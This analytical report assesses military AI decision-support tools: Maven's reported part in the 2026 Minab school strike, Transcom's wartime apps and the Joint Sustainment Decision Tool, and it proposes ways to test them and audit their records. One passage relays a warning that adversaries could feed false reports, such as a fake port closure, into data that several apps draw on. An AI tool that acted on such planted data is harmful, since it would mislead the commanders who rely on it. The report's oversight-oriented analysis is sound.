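International texts cover more kinds of tool but impose weaker obligations. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits and to guard against automation bias. The provision applies to "military AI capabilities" in general, so it should include a supply tool. But the declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and an assessor can at most ask a headquarters to show what training its officers received.

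Automation bias has also come up in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A draft text from May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it "as much as possible". Even if adopted, rules on autonomous weapons might not bind people who use software for other military tasks, such as planning a convoy.

In published accounts, these rules mostly cover weapon design, user training and commanders' responsibility. None appears to require a headquarters to keep the records needed to reconstruct a supply decision, so a commander who wants those records will have to order the staff to keep them.

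### Who was supposed to check?

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a school in the town of Minab. Palantir has since said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

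The part about data is reasonable, because Palantir doesn't run the military's intelligence database, just as the vendor in the ammunition example couldn't have known how many shells the battery had left. The part about spotting deficiencies is harder to judge without the contract. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. A vendor that knows this can at least show on screen what the software doesn't check.

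The Pentagon says humans make the decisions. An official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that software should process the data while a person applies "operational art, context, and legal intent". Breaking Defense reports that he acknowledged that humans and machines both make mistakes and argued that a good combination would make fewer.

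Critics worry that the human role will be reduced to clicking to approve. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars who warn that operators may become passive recipients of the software's output, including Dorsey and Bo (2025), who study AI in the targeting cycle.

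The Pentagon and its critics could both be right, because one person could approve every strike, or every delivery of shells, and have time to examine very few of them. Having "a human in the loop" establishes who gave the approval, which is enough for command responsibility. An assessor also needs to know whether that person had the time, the information and the authority to refuse. Planted errors, and records of what officers opened before approving, can help show this in both supply and targeting.

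Stanley's idea of humans and machines catching each other's mistakes also depends on everyone knowing which mistakes the machine looks for. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Minab, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If Palantir believed the military was checking the data and the staff believed Maven was, it's possible that nobody checked it.

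A headquarters can reduce this risk with a one-page list for each tool that shows which checks the software performs, which it doesn't, and who performs the rest. For the battery, one line might read: "The tool does not warn when reports stop. The ammunition sergeant phones any unit whose count is over 12 hours old."

### What outsiders can establish about Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts are higher, such as Klare's of more than 170 deaths. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

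For months the public could not even be sure who had fired. In early March, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes his promise to find the truth and share it "when we have it".

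The Pentagon has not published the investigation's report. Public knowledge of its findings comes mainly from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Several newspapers carry Bloomberg's accounts, but they all count as one source.

These officials described a series of smaller mistakes rather than a single disastrous decision. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise the list. Investigators also found gaps in the information about the site and too much reliance on AI. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm prevention teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but weren't mandatory, and it isn't clear that one would have saved the school.

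The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest, because outsiders can check much of it. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Stewart and Ali also found archived copies of the school's website. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. As with the battery's second report, someone in the organisation had the correct information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

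The part AI played is much less clear. Staff entered the site into Maven while it was still wrongly listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. According to the officials, some staff then trusted it to catch old information, and it gave no warning. If that is right, those staff made an error of omission.

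The database already labeled the school as a naval building, so this doesn't show that an algorithm misidentified it. A planner working through the same entries by hand would have seen the same wrong label. Slower work would have given people more time to question the label, but they might not have done so. Nobody has published evidence that the school would have survived if Central Command hadn't used Maven.

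Official accounts have also changed in emphasis. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error in wartime. He also writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated list that lacked adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role unclear. These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the later ones, since expecting too much of software that works as designed is a human error. But the planners and Palantir would each look better if the other were at fault.

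The six questions from the reconstruction test show how much is still missing:

| Question | What the public knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool show? | Maven held the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | What else appeared on planners' screens |
| How old were the data? | The site had visibly changed by about 2017 | The date of the entry, and whether Maven displayed it |
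| Which version was running? | Maven still included Claude when the war began | The exact version and which functions staff used |
| What did it advise? | The site was among the recommended first-day targets | Whether software or staff first recommended it, and on what grounds |
| Who approved it? | Central Command carried out the attack | Who approved this target and what they checked |
| Why? | Planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy before Iran could respond | Why they chose this building |

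Someone inside Central Command may be able to fill in the right-hand column, but only if the staff saved the records in February. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was to blame. It also suggests that an investigator who opened Maven today would see a different tool from the one the planners used.

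On this account, correction has progressed further than any other kind of accountability for Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It considered that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission can't convict anyone, so its finding doesn't settle legal liability.

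The duty to explain remains unmet. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on pressure from Congress in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report from the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials had described the investigation as all but complete for several months, but the Pentagon officially maintained that it was ongoing. As of November 2026, the report appears not to have been released.

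The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline, however, by continuing to call the investigation ongoing.

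## Two supply tools assessed: Transportation Command's wartime apps and the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moved troops and cargo for the same war, has been more open. In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, who described specific tools, the people who used them and, in one case, the work the tool replaced.

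An assessor can therefore start on all six checks: which decision a tool serves, whether its data are right, how good the public evidence is, whether its advice changes choices, whether people trust it too much or too little, and who is accountable for the result. The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is a useful second case because the Pentagon is still testing it, and the testers can still choose what to measure.

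### Thirty-three apps in two weeks

Data scientists and engineers at Transcom's analysis office, the Joint Distribution Process Analysis Center, used to work in a separate building and receive requests by email. When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the command's leaders moved some of them onto the floor of its global operations centre for the first time. Officers there brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of an app, which they then revised as users commented on it. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, all inside Maven.

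Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that Transcom had recently begun using Maven at the urging of its commander, General Randall Reed, and its operations directorate. Much of the slow work of connecting data feeds was therefore probably done before the war. A headquarters without those feeds would probably take longer than Transcom did to build apps.

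Seating the analysts beside the officers may have mattered as much as the software. An analyst who can see the duty officer's screens knows what the officer is trying to decide and by when, so is less likely to deliver a forecast too late to use. But sitting together also makes the tool's influence harder to isolate. If a data scientist suggests a different port, the idea may have come more from the data scientist than from the app.

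The number of apps that lasted is less certain than the number the specialists built. The Vanguard USA, a news site that summarised the interview, quotes Samuelson as saying that "about half" remain "in production" and in use. Vincent writes that some are still in use. If "about half" is right, 16 or 17 apps had lasted more than seven months by the time of the interview in late October, presumably because people found them worth keeping.

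"In production" is a software term for a live version, and a live app can run for months without anyone opening it. An abandoned app may have been used to answer an urgent question that soon stopped mattering. It wouldn't count as incorporated, yet it could have changed a bigger decision than any app still in production did.

### What the apps did

Each morning, Reed could ask one app what had happened in the past 24 hours. In about 15 seconds it returned a summary of what had moved and how much of it was late. Samuelson said this used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours". He probably meant that four or five people worked on it for several hours, but he could have meant four to five staff hours. The second reading gives a saving of at most 190 staff hours over the 38-day air campaign. Under the first, if five people had each spent three hours a day on the summary, the saving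 would be up to 570 staff hours. In either case the net saving is smaller, because specialists spent time building and maintaining the app.

According to Samuelson, the summary is routine and reaches the person in charge. Which decision it informs is less clear, because it describes the previous day. Reed might move aircraft from one route to another after seeing a list of late flights, but there appears to be no public example of this.

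An assessor could check the summary by picking 20 flights at random and comparing what the app reported with the airfields' own records of departures and arrivals. The assessor would also need to check how the app defines "late". If a flight leaves six hours behind its original schedule but someone has amended the schedule, the app might list it as on time. Even if there were 38 summaries, one for each day of the air campaign, and none contained a serious mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

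Another app served Transcom's political adviser, who had hundreds of pages of State Department cables to read. It scanned the cables as they arrived and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as reports that a country was restricting access to its bases or airspace. These summaries connect more directly to a decision, because planners have to reroute an aircraft if a country on its path closes its airspace.

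The danger is that the app will leave out important cables. Suppose 400 cables arrive, 20 of them matter, and the app selects 30, including 18 of the 20. The other two are among the 370 it set aside. Someone who reads 50 of those 370 at random has about a 75 percent chance of finding neither. A better test would have one person read every cable for several days without seeing the app's selection, and then compare that person's choices with the app's.

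The Vanguard USA also lists tools that combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand. Such forecasts could help Transcom load the right cargo before units ask for it. To test one of these tools, an assessor would save each forecast the day the tool makes it and later compare it with what units used. The assessor should test a simple rule, such as repeating last week's use, in the same way, since simple rules have proved hard to beat in military supply. Demand in a new war is also hard to forecast, because there is little recent use to learn from.

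Other tools filled gaps in data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and watercraft near the fighting. "Filling gaps" could mean finding missing figures in another database, which makes the data more complete, or estimating them. An estimate can be useful as long as the screen labels it as one.

Suppose an airfield last reported 1,000,000 gallons of fuel two days ago and normally uses 60,000 a day. The tool estimates that 880,000 gallons remain. But if ten tanker aircraft arrived just after the report and have each taken 20,000 gallons a day on top of normal use, the real figure is 480,000. The estimate is wrong where the war has changed fuel use, which is where planners most need an accurate number.

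### Where to put the tankers

The best-documented decision connected with these tools followed Spain's refusal to support the war from its territory. It is the best documented because outsiders could see aircraft move as a result of the decision. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that Spain wouldn't let the United States fly long-range bomber missions against Iran from Morón. According to *Europe Says No* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's company blog, Spain confirmed on 30 March that it had closed its airspace to American military aircraft connected with the war.

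Aircraft crossing the Atlantic on their way to the Middle East had to refuel in the air. Banker's *Марко Рубио за войната с Иран* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on an analysis in the magazine AirForces Monthly, describes several groups of tankers along the route. One group worked over the Azores, while others flew from Bulgaria, Romania and Crete to cover the central and eastern Mediterranean. Because of Spain's refusal, the United States moved 20 KC-135 tankers to bases in France and Germany, including Évreux, Avord and Ramstein. These tankers covered the western Mediterranean, where they met aircraft arriving from the Atlantic and escorted them east. They also supported B-52 bombers flying from Fairford in England.

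Planners had to decide which available airfields would let the tankers still do this job. Distance matters because a tanker burns the same fuel that it could give away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tanker takes off with 80 tonnes of fuel, burns 5 tonnes an hour and spends one hour at the meeting point:

One hour's flight from base: 80 − (3 × 5) = 65 tonnes to give away

Two hours' flight from base: 80 − (5 × 5) = 55 tonnes to give away

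If 20 tankers each fly once a day, flying from the more distant base uses an extra 200 tonnes of fuel a day. It might still be the better choice if the nearer base has too little parking space or can't supply enough fuel. Software can quickly make this kind of comparison for dozens of airfields.

There is little public evidence that software did so. The Vanguard USA, citing a July 2026 report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, writes that Transcom used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access, according to Samuelson. (An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) This account doesn't show what the agents compared, whether they ranked the airfields or who received the results.

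The Vanguard USA doesn't mention tankers in connection with the AI agents, and Banker doesn't mention AI, so the two accounts together don't show that AI found new locations for 20 tankers. It may have, but Transcom had other aircraft to reroute, and the agents may have been working on those.

Even if the agents did assess airfields for the tankers, planners might have made the same choice without the agents' help. Ramstein is one of the largest American air bases in Europe, so any planner would have thought of it. According to Banker, preparations for the refuelling operation began about two months before the first strikes. Reed told reporters in April that his command never plans around "a single point of success", according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*. If that is true, staff may already have had a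 list of alternatives when Spain refused.

The choice also depended on whether France and Germany would let the tankers in, which an assessment of runways couldn't determine. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained publicly about Spain and praised Portugal for agreeing before the Americans had explained the problem. A cable about which governments would agree might have mattered more than the airfield assessment, though no published account links the cable app to the move. Information about permission can also go out of date, as a stock count can. By August the United States was expanding B-52 capacity at Morón, the base it couldn't use for bombing missions in the spring.

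Évreux and Avord are the more interesting choices because they are French bases, and American planners may have known less about their parking space and fuel. The assessment probably changed the decision if the planners' first list left out Avord, the agents suggested it, and the order then sent tankers there. If all three bases were already on the list, the agents may only have saved the planners some work. If someone signed the order before the agents finished, the agents had no influence on it.

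Banker doesn't date the move, so the published accounts don't show which of these happened. The Vanguard USA places Spain's refusal "early in the operation", but the confirmed airspace closure came a month into the war. If the agents were responding to the closure, they weren't among the 33 apps from the first two weeks.

### If the software is wrong

The four or five people who used to compile Reed's morning briefing had to read the records, and they probably noticed some of the strange ones. An app that replaces them saves their time but removes their informal check. Transcom could test whether errors now go unnoticed by changing a few records in a copy of the data, for example making a cancelled flight appear to have landed, and seeing if anyone questions the summary.

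In September, Reed warned that enemies might manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026). An enemy wouldn't need to break into Maven to do this, since a false report that a port had closed might be enough if several apps drew on it. Reed's awareness of the risk is a good sign, but it doesn't measure how often Transcom's officers follow wrong advice.

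Sharing data between headquarters creates a related problem. According to The Vanguard USA, data feeds that Transcom built also appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, through shared links instead of slides and emails. Both headquarters see the same current figures, which is better than having slides that disagree. But if a feed breaks, both will have the same wrong figures, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to be responsible for telling Central Command when Transcom changes or closes a feed.

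The speed of development also makes past decisions harder to reconstruct. The specialists revised their apps continually and used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains AI agents.

Lawrence reports that Reed wants to move from predictable routes towards "randomized push logistics", in which a headquarters sends supplies without waiting for a request. Random routes make it harder for an enemy to guess where the trucks or ships will go. They also make it harder for a reviewer to judge a bad outcome, because even a sensible system will sometimes choose a route that turns out badly. The software would have to save the full list of acceptable routes so that a reviewer could check whether the chosen route was on it.

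### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded two contracts to prototype the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* lists the organisations testing it: the US commands for the Pacific and for North America, US Army Europe and Africa, and the Defense Logistics Agency. The first phase is due to end in March 2027.

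The tool is meant to gather supply data from the armed services and from commands such as Transcom, then use AI to predict problems. The military divides its supplies into classes, such as food, clothing and fuel, each with its own supply chain. The chains overlap in places, so one damaged port could delay several classes at once. Planners want to find those points early, and the tool is also meant to recommend what to do about them.

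Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey, who plans future operations in Northern Command's logistics directorate, gave Federal News Network the most detailed account of its use. He said a deployment plan can have thousands of rows, and people struggle to see where two movements will conflict. He also wants a "sandbox" where planners can try out imaginary events without affecting real data. For example, they might simulate a flood closing a railway line and compare moving supplies by road, sea or air instead. He expects the software to produce an answer in seconds, compared with days or weeks for a group using a spreadsheet.

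The seconds cover only the calculation, though. Planners also have to prepare the data and check whether the recommended trucks exist.

Toomey also hopes the tool will reduce bias, because people who have worked hard on a plan want it to win. This is a real problem, and a reviewer with no stake in the plan could help, but software can have its own biases. If the Army reports its stocks more fully than the Navy does, a plan that relies on Army supplies may look safer than it is. Toomey says the AI can examine a plan more deeply than staff who lack the necessary expertise, but those staff are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

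The same concern applies to his wish for a tool that people outside logistics can learn to use in a few minutes. "I don't need a 25-step click path", he said, and he is surely right that a tool that needs one will go unused. But an easier tool will also be used by officers who don't recognize an impossible-looking stock figure. Testers should therefore give cases with planted errors to both logisticians and non-logisticians.

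### What its tests would have to measure

Toomey and his colleagues give the developers feedback "almost daily". This should make the tool easier to use, and it shows that some staff are spending time on it, but not that they have incorporated it into their decisions. A test of that should start from one recurring decision at each organisation. For Northern Command, this might be which transport to use for emergency supplies after a hurricane, and for the Defense Logistics Agency, how many spare parts to buy.

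The testers could then plant conflicts in a deployment plan, such as two ships booked into the same berth on the same day. Suppose, with invented results, that they plant 20 conflicts:

| Result | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conflicts found | 17 | 9 |
| False alarms | 43 | 4 |
| Planted conflicts corrected before the deadline | 12 | 9 |

The tool found almost twice as many conflicts as the planners did by hand. But only 28 percent of its 60 flags were real conflicts, and the planners ran out of time after correcting 12 of the 17 it found. The gain in corrections is therefore 15 percentage points (60 percent against 45), much smaller than the gain in detection. With so few conflicts, that gain could also be due to chance. The testers would need about 170 conflicts in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

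The last row matters most for incorporation because it counts changes to plans. The testers should also record planners' first choices, since a planner may already have spotted the conflict.

If each contract produces its own prototype, the Pentagon could compare them by giving both the same data. If they recommend different ports, planners will have good reason to look closely, because one prototype may be wrong or the two may weigh cost and speed differently. If they agree, the recommendation could still be wrong, because both could have used the same incorrect stock figure.

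Sandbox results need a longer follow-up. If planners use the sandbox in January to write a hurricane plan and a commander follows that plan in September, the tool has influenced the decision even if nobody opens it that week. Someone tracing the September order would have to find out where the plan came from. If nobody turns a sandbox result into a plan or an order, the sandbox is useful for training but hasn't influenced a real decision.

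### The two tools compared

The ratings below cover only what the software did and reflect published accounts as of November 2026.

| Check | Transcom's wartime apps | Joint Sustainment Decision Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does its output reach a named decision? | Claimed by an official: agents assessed airfields after Spain's refusal | Unknown: Toomey describes types of decision |
| Do its data match the real supplies and movements? | Unknown | Unknown |
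| Do staff use it in real work? | Claimed by an official: about 33 apps in two weeks of war | Unknown: an official describes only prototype testing |
| Does its advice change choices? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do staff trust it too much or too little? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can someone reconstruct a decision and establish who answers for it? | Unknown | Unknown |

No entry in the table is rated "shown". The evidence is strong enough to show that the tankers moved, but not that the software played a part. The ratings for the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool are not a criticism of it, since it is a prototype still in its first phase. Transcom's ratings are more surprising, because the evidence that people used its apps is good by the standards of this field.

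Samuelson described specific jobs that the apps did for specific people in wartime. If he did say that about half the apps remain in use, he was conceding that the other half don't, which a vendor would be unlikely to admit in a brochure. An assessor could reasonably believe that Transcom's staff relied on several of these apps, at least to save time.

Nearly all of this comes from Samuelson, who told the specialists to build the apps. Vincent, The Vanguard USA and Air & Space Forces Magazine all report what he said, so their articles count as one source. The Vanguard USA says it found no second independent report of the 33 apps, and it notes that DefenseScoop didn't report any independent check of the time savings.

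Reed is a valuable second witness because he could judge the morning summary himself. In April he told DefenseScoop that "smart" systems had helped "speed up the development of options and decisions". But he named no tool or decision, and he had earlier pushed for Maven. Wider evidence is also scarce. Several sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed little about Maven's progress from scattered deployments to fuller use across the combatant commands.

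### Three records that would settle it

The first is a list of all 33 apps, with the decision each one served, the date an operations officer last opened it, and any orders that used its output. Transcom probably has most of this in Maven's logs. The list would show whether "about half" refers to apps that are still running or apps in regular use. If 16 are still running but officers opened only five of them in October, five are in regular use. The orders would show whether officers used those five for decisions or only for briefings.

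The second is the file on the Spanish bases, which should contain the planners' own list of airfields, the agents' assessment and the signed order, each with its time. These would show whether the agents were working on the tankers and whether they added an airfield that the planners had missed. One such case would be good evidence that the tool changed one decision.

To find out whether this happens more generally, Transcom would need a third piece of evidence, a comparison of planners working with and without the agents' help. The tankers' new bases are public knowledge, so the comparison would have to use a new problem, perhaps a different country closing its airfields. Suppose 30 planners take part, and 12 of the 15 with the agents' assessment choose a particular airfield, compared with 4 of the 15 without it. The difference would be 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about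 30, so the assessment almost certainly influenced their choices. Experienced planners who don't know which group made which choice could then judge whether that airfield was better.

Much of this material will be classified, but Government Accountability Office auditors with the right clearances could still check the records independently. They could publish only how many apps officers still use, how many of those feed into an order, and in how many cases the order changed.
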